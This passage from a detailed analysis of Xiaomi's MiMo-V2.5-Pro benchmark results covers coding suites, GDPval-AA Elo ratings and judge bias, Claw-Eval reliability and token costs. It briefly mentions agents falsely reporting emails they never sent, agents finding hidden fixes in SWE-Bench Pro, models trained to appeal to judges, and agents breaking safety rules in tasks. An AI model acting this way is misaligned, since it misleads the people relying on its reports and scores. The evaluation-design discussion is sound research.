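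"Closing the gap" also implies that an earlier model was further behind. When Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro, it gave no score on this suite. Instead, it reported that its engineers found the model felt close to Claude Opus 4.6 in use. If so, MiMo-V2.5-Pro had little gap left to close. Such a vague judgement can fit two different models, which is a good reason to prefer even a poorly documented score.

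### MiMo Code Bench in October 2026

Six months later, Xiaomi published results on something called MiMo Code Bench. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 40.4, compared with 73.7 on MiMo Coding Bench in April.

| Model | MiMo Coding Bench, April 2026 | MiMo Code Bench, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 71.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | – |
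| Claude Opus 5 | – | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | – | 63.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | – | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59.3 |

The evaluation settings section of *MiMo-V2.6* describes the benchmark in one sentence as an in-house evaluation of coding agents on diverse tasks. That description would also fit the April suite, but the section doesn't mention the earlier name or say whether Xiaomi renamed, revised or replaced the test. The new name might refer to the MiMo Code harness, though the paper doesn't say so.

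The model's published weights did not change, so something about the test must have changed to cause the fall from 73.7 to 40.4.

A different harness or effort setting is unlikely to explain all of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 33-point drop. The largest harness effect among the April models' coding scores was GPT-5.4's loss of almost ten points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The other scores also suggest that the October test is harder or more strictly graded. Claude Opus 5 is three releases newer than Opus 4.6, yet it scored 8.5 points lower in October than Opus 4.6 did in April. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also scored below its predecessor's April result. Both companies' coding models are unlikely to have become worse, and it would be normal for Xiaomi to want harder tasks once models were scoring in the high seventies.

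Scores within the October column are easier to compare. Xiaomi says it ran every comparison model that has adjustable reasoning effort at the highest setting, which it did not say about the closed models in April. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is 22.8 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 18.9 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 28.2 behind Claude Opus 5. The gap to MiMo-V2.6-Pro may be somewhat inflated if the test resembles the newer model's training tasks, but that can't explain the large leads of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

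A rival came first again, this time by 5.4 points. A rival also won Xiaomi's private test of visual coding, where GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly beat MiMo-V2.6-Pro. (Xiaomi's private cybersecurity test has no scores for rivals.) So the April result was not a one-off, and Xiaomi seems willing to publish private tests that its newest model loses.

Xiaomi has not published October scores for any of the April rivals, so we can't tell whether MiMo-V2.5-Pro is further behind Opus 4.6 on these harder tasks than it was in April. The gap could be wider, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro when the terminal tasks became harder.

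## How good is its professional work, as measured by GDPval-AA?

GDPval-AA has models produce spreadsheets, slide decks and other office documents, and rates them by how often a judge prefers their work. On 29 April 2026, MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a rating of 1577, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. It was clearly behind GPT-5.4 (1674), probably a little behind Claude Opus 4.6 (1619), about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro (1554) and far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (1314). No open-weight model had a higher rating. Its ratings on later versions of the test are much lower, largely because Artificial Analysis changed the scale.

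### From GDPval to GDPval-AA

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work that people are paid to do. According to systems-analysis.ru's encyclopedia article *GDPval-AA v2*, OpenAI took the nine industries that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and picked the best-paid occupations in each that are mainly knowledge work. Professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, created 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

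One task is for a touring band's audio technician. The instructions, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, require a one-page PDF stage plan with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. It is easy to miss that the bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need a separate connection box, and that the drummer wants a monitor at about the ten o'clock position.

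A task like this has no single correct answer, so OpenAI paid experts to compare each model's work with a professional's, without telling them which was which. The experts rated the work of the best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47–48% of the tasks.

Paying experts is too slow and expensive for a leaderboard with hundreds of models, so Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA as an automated version, using the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five for each occupation. Every model works in the same harness, called Stirrup, which lets it run commands on an isolated computer, search the web, read web pages and hand in files. The first version allowed 100 turns per task, where a turn is one message from the model plus any tool calls in it.

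The shared harness removes the main problem with the coding scores, but it may still suit some models better than others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes the current version, says only models that accept images get a tool for viewing them. MiMo-V2.5-Pro reads only text, so it can't look at a page it has laid out, although the judge sees images of that page. This probably wasn't a large handicap in April, because the smaller MiMo-V2.5 accepts images but rated 22 points lower.

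### How the judge's choices become a rating

For each comparison, the judge receives the task, its reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random, and picks the one that better responds to the task. The first version had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could also call a tie, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis later replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the April rivals.

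Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the model's rating minus its opponent's. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Ties count as half a win for each side.

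Artificial Analysis calculates ratings from all the comparisons together, finding the set that makes the actual results most likely, whereas chess ratings change after each game. It first compares each new model with a wide range of opponents, then mostly with models of similar strength, because a predictable result adds little information.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its predictions. Artificial Analysis therefore has to set the scale by giving one model a fixed rating, called the anchor. In the first version, it set GPT-5.1 without reasoning to 1000. A rating of 1577 is relative to that model, and the scale has no maximum score.

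### The ratings in April 2026

The Decoder reported that Xiaomi gave MiMo-V2.5-Pro's GDPval-AA rating as 1581 at launch. Other accounts give 1578, and the leaderboard showed 1577 a few days after the launch. These are probably the same measurement at slightly different times. Xiaomi almost certainly did not produce the rating by itself, since the rating depends on comparisons with the other models on the leaderboard.

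The figure 1578 is the GDPval-AA rating, though some press coverage mistakenly calls it a "composite intelligence score". Artificial Analysis's composite score is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average that can't go above 100. GDPval-AA was one component of that index at the time.

All ratings in the table below are from 29 April. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which reflects the limited number of comparisons. The last column is calculated with the Elo formula.

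| Model and setting | Rating | Range | Expected win rate against MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 1674 | 1640–1706 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 1619 | 1588–1652 | 56% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1577 | 1550–1604 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high effort | 1558 | 1529–1589 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max effort | 1554 | 1525–1583 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1314 | 1288–1341 | 18% |

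Comparing ratings from the same date changes the results slightly. GPT-5.4's March rating of 1667 is 86 points above Xiaomi's 1581, which gives GPT-5.4 an expected win rate of 62%. On 29 April its lead was 97 points, which gives 64%. Xiaomi's 1581 against DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1554 gives Xiaomi an expected win rate of 54%, compared with 53% from the leaderboard's figures.

If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on the gap between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Opus 4.6 is about 42 points, the same size as the gap. Opus 4.6 could plausibly win between 50% and 62% of their comparisons. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4's lead over MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro are both far too large to be due to chance.

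If Opus 4.6 leads on GDPval-AA, that would match the result of Xiaomi's private coding test, where Opus 4.6 also came first. GDPval-AA is better evidence of a lead because it is an independent test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rating is surprising, since it was close to the other April models on the coding tests. The rating seems more likely to reflect weakness at producing finished documents than a lack of general ability. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released a month later in its lighter and cheaper line of models, reached 1656.

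Newer closed models were further ahead. GPT-5.5 scored 1777 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1753, so the formula predicts that judges would prefer their work to MiMo-V2.5-Pro's about three times out of four.

Some of these models score much lower without reasoning. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1571 with reasoning and 1298 without it, a loss of 273 points. GPT-5.4 fell further, from 1674 to 1342, and at low effort it scored 1503, below MiMo-V2.5-Pro with reasoning. Opus 4.6 still scored 1591 without extended reasoning. For someone who needs quick answers, its advantage over MiMo-V2.5-Pro is therefore much bigger than in the main ratings.

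### Why ratings change when the models don't

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro, had a GDPval-AA rating of 1426 in March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026). Its rating fell to 1415 in late April and 1406 in early June. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating rose from 1633 in March to 1676 in late April. That 43-point rise is as large as the April gap between Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

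Existing ratings change partly because new models are added. One model may be good at spreadsheets and another at slides, so a single rating for each model can't predict the results between some pairs. The fitted ratings are a compromise between all the results, and each new opponent changes them slightly. If models differed only in overall strength, adding one would hardly affect the others' ratings.

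A new judge may also favour different models. Artificial Analysis changed judges while the first version was in use, and revised its results to account for rare failures of the isolated computer that models work on. One or both may have contributed to larger score changes, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 1428 around January to 1470 in late April.

The April rivals' ratings changed much less. On 18 March, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.4 at 1667 and Opus 4.6 at 1606, and by late April they had gained 7 and 13 points. None of the four rivals' ratings or confidence intervals changed between then and June, probably because Artificial Analysis had stopped updating those entries.

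### The second version, with human work at 1000

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced GDPval-AA v2. The new version raised the limit to 250 turns, installed more software on the models' computer and replaced the single judge with a panel of three models, one of which decides each comparison. It also moved the scale's anchor so that a score of 1000 represents the work of human professionals.

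The new anchor lowered every model's score. Claude Opus 4.8 fell 252 points, from 1890 to 1638, and GPT-5.5 fell 238, from 1769 to 1531. The gap between them shrank only from 121 points to 107, so these two models compare much as they did under the old version.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's rating on v2 was reportedly about 1265. That figure is less certain than the April ones, because Artificial Analysis announced ratings only for the three leading models. If it is right, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's rating fell 306 points between the versions, about 245 of them because of the new scale. The other 60 or so would mean it fell further behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

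The higher turn limit could explain such a loss if the stronger models made better use of the extra turns. The loss could also be ordinary drift in the scores, since Claude Fable 5, the leader when v2 launched, fell from 1818 to roughly 1756 by July.

Other open-weight models had clearly overtaken MiMo-V2.5-Pro by August. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports v2 ratings of 1685 for Kimi K3, 1558 for an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1508 for GLM-5.2. The DeepSeek result is the most striking because V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, just over a quarter as many as MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In April, its preview version was at least 160 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it again without changing its size or design, and the updated version was almost 300 points ahead, if MiMo-V2.5-Pro's reported v2 rating of 1265 is right.

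### Version 2.1 and the rating of 1107

Artificial Analysis changed the scale again in September 2026. Version 2.1 is anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, whose rating is fixed at 1600. Xiaomi's October comparison lists v2.1 ratings of 1107 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 1673 for its successor MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and 1708 for Claude Opus 5.

The figure for Opus 5 is close to its score on the public leaderboard, which was 1730 ± 18 in late November. Opus 5 ranked 15th there, so a model with 1673 would be outside the top 15, which includes neither Xiaomi model. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866.

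A fall from 1265 to 1107 doesn't mean that MiMo-V2.5-Pro's work became worse. Besides the anchor, v2.1 changed the method for fitting ratings. The new method, Crowd-BT, allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker submission. In its usual form, the chance that a judge prefers a model's work is

*ηp* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the expected win rate from the Elo formula and *η* is the chance that the judge picks the submission that deserves to win. Artificial Analysis estimates the judges' quality from past comparisons.

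Allowing for judging errors tends to spread the ratings out. Suppose, for illustration, that judges are right 90% of the time and prefer one model's work to another's in 87% of comparisons. The older method would put the two models about 330 points apart. Crowd-BT would treat some of the preferred model's losses as judging errors and put them about 566 points apart, the same as the gap between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A gap of that size on v2.1 is therefore less extreme than it would have been in April, but still very large.

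It is unclear whether the April order held in later versions of GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis says v2.1 largely preserved the order of models from v2, but it does not say this about the change from the first version to v2. Neither its v2 announcement nor the v2.1 top 15 includes any of the April rivals. GPT-5.4 probably stayed ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably stayed behind it, because changes in method would have had to shift the gap by 100 points or more to reverse either order. The order of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro was uncertain even in April.

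### Can a model judge professional work?

In OpenAI's study, two experts gave the same verdict on which of two documents was better about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. A model judge may therefore agree with an expert nearly as often as another expert would. However, Artificial Analysis uses different judges from OpenAI's and has not published the same comparison for them.

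Individual verdicts can be unreliable without ruining the ranking. If a judge's errors are random, they push every win rate towards 50% and make the gaps look smaller, but with enough comparisons the better model still comes out ahead. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise judgements agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks that have known answers. This is encouraging, but a stage plan or a sales presentation has no answer key, and a judge's own taste has the most room to affect its verdicts on such work.

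Errors that always favour the same model don't cancel out. The most obvious risk is that graders may reward polished formatting. OpenAI found that human graders put Claude Opus 4.1 first overall, with especially good results on appearance, although GPT-5 was better at accuracy and following instructions. The problem therefore isn't limited to model judges. GDPval-AA produces a single verdict, so readers can't tell how much of a model's rating comes from presentation. Artificial Analysis has since built another test of office work, AA-Briefcase, which rates analysis and presentation separately.

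Invented facts are another risk, because they can be hard to spot in a document that looks professional. GDPval-AA's judges receive the reference files and could notice such errors, but the published method includes no separate check for them. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey found that invented content was a main reason lawyers rejected one of two otherwise thorough documents, and the legal test now gives no credit for a document with a serious invention.

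A judge might also prefer work by models from its own family. *Artificial Analysis*, notes on an interview with the firm's George Cameron and Micah-Hill Smith, reports that the firm tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively and found no such bias. The April ratings are consistent with that finding, since a Google model was the judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished last of the April rivals by 240 points. If the judge did favour Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's work was even weaker than its rating suggests. No Xiaomi or DeepSeek model was a judge, so such a bias is unlikely to explain MiMo-V2.5-Pro's good result.

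On v2.1, the judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Opus 5 sometimes judges its own work. Using models from three companies limits any resulting bias. Artificial Analysis also checked a similar panel on the legal test and found minimal bias.

Model judges seem somewhat generous to models when comparing their work with a human's. GPT-5 at high effort was 596 points behind Opus 4.8 on the first version of GDPval-AA. If that gap carried over to v2, GPT-5 would score about 1042 and be expected to beat human professionals 56% of the time. OpenAI's experts placed GPT-5 second to Claude Opus 4.1, so they rated it as good as or better than the professionals on less than 48% of tasks. The setups differed, so this is only a rough check, but it is a reason to be careful with MiMo-V2.5-Pro's v2 rating of about 1265, which implies that its work would beat a professional's 82% of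 the time. The tasks also come with complete instructions and need only one attempt, while professionals usually have to work out what a client wants and revise their drafts.

Training may also have taught MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the successor to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, to appeal to model judges as well as to do better work. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi had a grader compare groups of 16 attempts at the same task and reward the better ones, even among solutions that passed the same tests. GDPval-AA compares submissions in a similar way. Xiaomi explains the method mainly with tasks that have tests, so any effect on office documents is a guess. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also accepts images, so it can check the layout of its own documents, which alone could explain some of its lead over MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

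## Does it finish agent tasks reliably, and with fewer tokens?

Claw-Eval tests whether an agent can complete the same task correctly three times in a row. MiMo-V2.5-Pro did so on 63.8% of tasks, compared with 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 60.3% for GPT-5.4 and 57.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xiaomi says its model used 40–60% fewer tokens than these three rivals. The benchmark paper's token counts for the rivals roughly fit this claim, but the count for MiMo-V2.5-Pro comes only from Xiaomi.

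### What the agent has to do

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks in three groups. The 161 General tasks are office and technical jobs, such as sorting email or finding out why a server is failing. Many use simulated services, including a mail system, a calendar and a customer database. The 101 Multimodal tasks involve videos, images and visual documents, so they can't be used to test MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which reads only text.

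In the 38 Multi-turn tasks, another model plays a client who wants professional advice but holds back important facts until the agent asks. One client wants to pay off part of a mortgage early. Before answering, the agent has to find out the outstanding principal, interest rate, repayment scheme and number of instalments paid so far.

Some tasks contain a trap. In one, an email asks the agent to tell "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people called Zhang, so the agent should ask which one. Nine of the 14 models that Ye and colleagues tested scored zero on all three attempts because they picked a Zhang and sent the message. In another task, the to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as full, and no model passed on any attempt.

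Every model works in the same simple harness, with no model-specific instructions. Ye and colleagues avoided commercial harnesses because these change from one release to the next. This was sensible, since *ClawProBench* (2026) found that the share of tasks one model passed in all three attempts varied by 14.7 percentage points across four releases of OpenClaw, a popular agent harness. The shared harness doesn't seem to handicap Xiaomi's models. It rejected 1.4% of the tool calls from MiMo-V2-Pro and 2.1% of those from Opus 4.6.

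### How Claw-Eval grades an attempt

The grader uses three records of each attempt: a trace of everything the agent wrote and did, each simulated service's log of the requests it received, and a snapshot of the files and other results after the agent has stopped. With these, it can catch an agent that reports sending an email it never sent. The grading scripts and reference answers enter the agent's environment only after it has finished, so it can't find them the way some agents found the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro.

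Ye and colleagues split the tasks into 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Fixed rules check the items that have a definite answer, such as whether a file exists, and a judge model scores the rest. On a sample of 300 judged items, the judges gave exactly the same score as human reviewers 95% of the time.

The score for one attempt is

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted score on the rubric items. The test can deliberately cause errors in the agent's tools, and robustness is the share of the affected tool types that the agent later got to work, or 1 if there were no such errors. Safety is 1 unless the agent does something the task forbids, such as emailing an unauthorised person or deleting a calendar event that nobody asked it to delete. A single violation reduces both safety and the overall score to 0. The test has 125 of these safety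 rules across 86 tasks.

An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75. An agent that meets no tool errors gets the full 0.2 for robustness, so it can pass with a completion of only about 69%. One email-sorting attempt passed with a completion of 0.84 and a total score of 0.87. An attempt that passes therefore got most of the work right and broke no safety rule, but it may still contain mistakes.

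Fixed rules catch safety violations that a judge model can miss. Ye and colleagues gave a judge model the full transcripts and the grading code, and it still missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules had caught. Human reviewers agreed with the rules in all 12 cases.

### What Pass^3 measures

Pass^3 is the share of tasks that a model passes in all three attempts, which makes it a stricter test of reliability than a single attempt. If a model has an 86% chance of passing a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.86³, or about 64%.

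MiMo-V2.5-Pro's true pass rate per attempt is probably well below 86%, because that estimate assumes that every task is equally hard. The assumption is wrong for Opus 4.6, which passed 70.4% of tasks every time. If the tasks were equally hard, that would take an 89% chance of passing each attempt, and Opus would almost never fail the same task three times. But it failed almost 18% of tasks three times, and its true pass rate per attempt was between 74% and 78%.

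The paper also reports Pass@3, the share of tasks passed at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 are almost equal on this measure, with 165 and 164 of 199 tasks, but Gemini was less consistent, passing 115 tasks every time to Opus's 140. Xiaomi gives no Pass@3 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it is unclear whether the model mostly failed tasks it can't do or tasks it passes only some of the time.

Pass^3 does not count failures of a company's servers. Claw-Eval (2026), the project's software page, says the team manually restarts attempts interrupted by a network or API error until three are complete. A customer whose requests fail at busy times would see worse reliability than the score suggests.

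Unreliable tools also make models less consistent. When Ye and colleagues made 60% of the calls to simulated services fail or stall, Opus 4.6 still passed 77% of the General tasks at least once, but its Pass^3 fell to 56.5%. They published no results from this test for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

### Which tasks does the 63.8% cover?

Xiaomi rounds the 63.8% to 64% on its release page and doesn't say which tasks it covers. It probably covers the 199 tasks in the General and Multi-turn groups, because 127 out of 199 is 63.8%, and no whole number of tasks gives that percentage of the 161 General tasks alone or of all 300. The paper's overall scores also cover these 199 tasks, so the figures are probably comparable.

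| Model | Passed at least once | Pass^3 | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 67.8% | 135 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | 63.8% | 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 60.3% | 120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% | 115 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 76.4% | 57.8% | 115 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro passed 13 fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 and seven more than GPT-5.4. It also trails Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model. As with SWE-Bench Pro, nobody has published how many tasks only one of the two models passed. If there were 51 such tasks in each comparison, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one with GPT-5.4 about 40% of the time, and one as large as the gap with Opus about 9% of the time. Opus is probably the more reliable model, but the order of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GPT-5.4 could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is a little greater,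 because some tasks are Chinese and English versions of the same scenario.

Which model plays the client can also change the scores. In the main results, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the client in the Multi-turn tasks and judges the advice. When GPT-5.4 did both instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Pass^3 on those tasks fell from 65.8% to 34.2%, and GPT-5.4's own fell from 60.5% to 47.4%. Opus came first both times. Xiaomi does not say which model it used. A 13-point change on the 38 Multi-turn tasks moves the overall score by 2.5 points, which is most of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead over GPT-5.4.

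Higher reasoning effort greatly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Pass^3 on the General tasks but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Gemini scored 32.3% at low effort, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%. The paper says it used each model's highest setting, but it ran GPT-5.4 at high, one step below xhigh. Using xhigh would probably not have changed much, since GPT-5.4's three scores are so close.

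Ye and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 40.2%, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro. V3.2 is from an earlier generation, so its score is a poor guide to how V4 Pro would do.

They later tested some newer models on the General tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% of them in all three attempts, compared with 70.8% for Opus 4.6, so progress on consistency has been fairly slow. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.9%.

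### Why older Claw-Eval scores don't match

In March 2026, Xiaomi published Claw-Eval scores of 61.5 for MiMo-V2-Pro and 66.3 for Opus 4.6. These scores are consistent with passing 64 and 69 of 104 tasks, and the other scores in the same list also fit a 104-task test. Version 1.1.0 of the benchmark added 35 multimodal tasks for a total of 139, so the previous version must have had 104.

On the 199 tasks in the paper, MiMo-V2-Pro scored lower than it did in March and Opus 4.6 scored higher, so the gap between them grew from about five points to almost 13. Against the paper's scores, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 63.8% is 6.6 points behind Opus 4.6 and six points ahead of its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro. Comparing it with the March scores would make those differences look smaller, at 2.5 and 2.3 points.

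*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also changed the test, using 104 Claw-Eval tasks and its own judge. Its agent had a Pass^3 of 78.4% before the researchers applied the method they were studying. This is higher than any overall score in the Claw-Eval paper, but it doesn't show that the agent was better than Opus 4.6, because the tasks and judge were different.

### Is Claw-Eval Xiaomi's benchmark?

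The Claw-Eval paper lists only Peking University and the University of Hong Kong as author affiliations and acknowledges support from Chinese public research funds, though some press coverage calls the benchmark Xiaomi's own.

However, some of the Claw-Eval paper's authors also work or have worked at Xiaomi. The project's lead, Lei Li, is a doctoral student in Hong Kong whose CV lists a job in Xiaomi's LLM Core Team since January 2025. Another author, Hanglong Lv, was an intern on the same team while working on *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about simulated users. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists both as core contributors to an earlier Xiaomi model. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also lists a Bowen Ye, presumably the Claw-Eval paper's first author.

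So the benchmark is not Xiaomi's, but it is not fully independent of the company. There is no sign that this skewed the scores. Claude models hold the top two places, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro only ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team has also published its tasks and grading code, so a rival could rerun the whole test.

A more realistic worry is that people who know what the benchmark rewards also help train Xiaomi's models. In the later paper, Lv and colleagues trained MiMo-V2-Flash on about 6,300 conversations with simulated users, which raised its score by 15.7% on a new test they had built on top of Claw-Eval. They checked that the training data contained none of the test material, so this was legitimate training for a useful skill, but Claw-Eval's Multi-turn tasks measure the same skill. The paper dates from August 2026, and it is unclear whether MiMo-V2.5-Pro had similar training in the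 spring. Ye and colleagues keep a private set of extra tasks in case models become too well adapted to the public ones.

### What the token count includes

Xiaomi says MiMo-V2.5-Pro used an average of about 70,000 tokens per trajectory on Claw-Eval, counting both input and output. Nearly all of these are input tokens, because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step, including the instructions and every earlier tool result. It has to do this because a model keeps no memory between requests.

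Suppose a task starts with *p* tokens of instructions and each tool call adds *a* tokens to the conversation. After *n* tool calls and a final answer, the total input is

(*n* + 1)*p* + *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With 3,000 tokens of instructions, 600 tokens per call and 14 calls, the total is 108,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 11,400 tokens long at the end. With seven calls, the total is 40,800, or 62% less. A model that needs half as many steps can therefore save more than half of the tokens, even if it writes just as much at each step.

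The measurements in the Claw-Eval paper show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 used 183,000 tokens per attempt on the General tasks, and about 5,500 of them, or 3%, were output. *ClawMark* (2026), another test of office agents, counted 338.8 million input tokens and 1.77 million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so output was about 0.5% of the total. Xiaomi's claim is therefore mostly about how much text its model rereads, and is little evidence of whether the model thinks or writes more briefly.

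Artificial Analysis instead counted the output tokens that models produced while running its Intelligence Index. In March, Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2-Pro, used 77 million, compared with 89 million for Kimi K2.5 and 109 million for GLM-5, two other Chinese models with similar scores. This makes Xiaomi's claim about the new model a little more plausible but doesn't test it, because these figures don't include MiMo-V2.5-Pro or the three closed rivals.

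### Does MiMo-V2.5-Pro use 40–60% fewer tokens?

If 70,000 tokens is 40–60% fewer than the rivals used, the rivals used about 117,000 to 175,000. Ye and colleagues published their own token counts for the General tasks.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Saving with 70,000 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | 39% | $0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 183,000 | 62% | $0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | 69% | $0.51 |

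Xiaomi's range is about right for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but too low for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the seven models Ye and colleagues measured, Gemini 3 Flash used the fewest tokens, 82,000, but its Pass^3 was much lower than that of any April rival they tested. If Xiaomi's number is correct, its model uses unusually few tokens for how reliable it is.

The comparison isn't exact, because Xiaomi's 70,000 probably also covers the Multi-turn tasks, which might need fewer tokens. But even if MiMo-V2.5-Pro had used no tokens on the Multi-turn tasks, its average on the General tasks would be about 87,000, still 24% less than Opus 4.6 and 53% less than GPT-5.4. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file may count as more tokens for one model than for another.

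Reasoning effort is a bigger problem for the comparison with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 ran at medium instead of high effort, its average number of tool calls fell from 18.1 to 15.1 and its maximum conversation length fell from 49,000 tokens to 29,000. Its Pass^3 rose slightly. If its total token use fell in proportion to both, it would use roughly 90,000 tokens at medium effort. By that rough estimate, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's saving would shrink from 62% to about 22%. Xiaomi does not say what effort setting it used for GPT-5.4.

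Lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's effort is not a good way to save tokens. At low effort it made about half as many tool calls as at high effort and lost more than 23 points of Pass^3. Ye and colleagues found that the most common reason for failing a General task three times was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. An agent can use fewer tokens by skipping files it should have read, so a low token count is only useful if the score stays high. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score is competitive with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Xiaomi also describes Opus 4.6 as having a "comparable" capability level, but this overstates the similarity, since Opus passed 13 more tasks.

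Token counts are also a poor guide to cost. DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much, at $0.07 per attempt. Xiaomi charges the same for MiMo-V2.5-Pro as for MiMo-V2-Pro, $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. If 3% of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's tokens are output, as with GPT-5.4, an attempt would also cost about $0.07. Each task it passes three times out of three would then cost about $0.35, including failed attempts, compared with about $2.70 for each of the three closed rivals.

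Most of that saving over Opus 4.6 comes from Xiaomi's lower price per token, while more of the saving over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from using fewer tokens. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the gap with Opus somewhat, since Anthropic takes 90% off the price of input stored from an earlier request and Xiaomi takes off 80%.

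## How does it compare on hard questions, factual knowledge and very long inputs?

MiMo-V2.5-Pro trailed the closed models by more on hard academic questions and factual knowledge than on coding. According to Artificial Analysis, the three leading open-weight models scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, a test of facts that penalises wrong guesses, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored +4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro +33. On inputs of one million tokens, however, Xiaomi reported higher scores for its model than OpenAI published for GPT-5.4.

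### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions from subject experts, with an emphasis on mathematics. Some are multiple choice and the rest have a short exact answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* quotes one that asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Another is about the forces on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rigid rod.

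The organisers tested every proposed question on leading models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rejected any that the models could answer. Two rounds of expert review followed. Screening questions this way may make the exam unfairly hard for those models. If their successors share some of their weaknesses, it also slightly favours a newcomer like Xiaomi.

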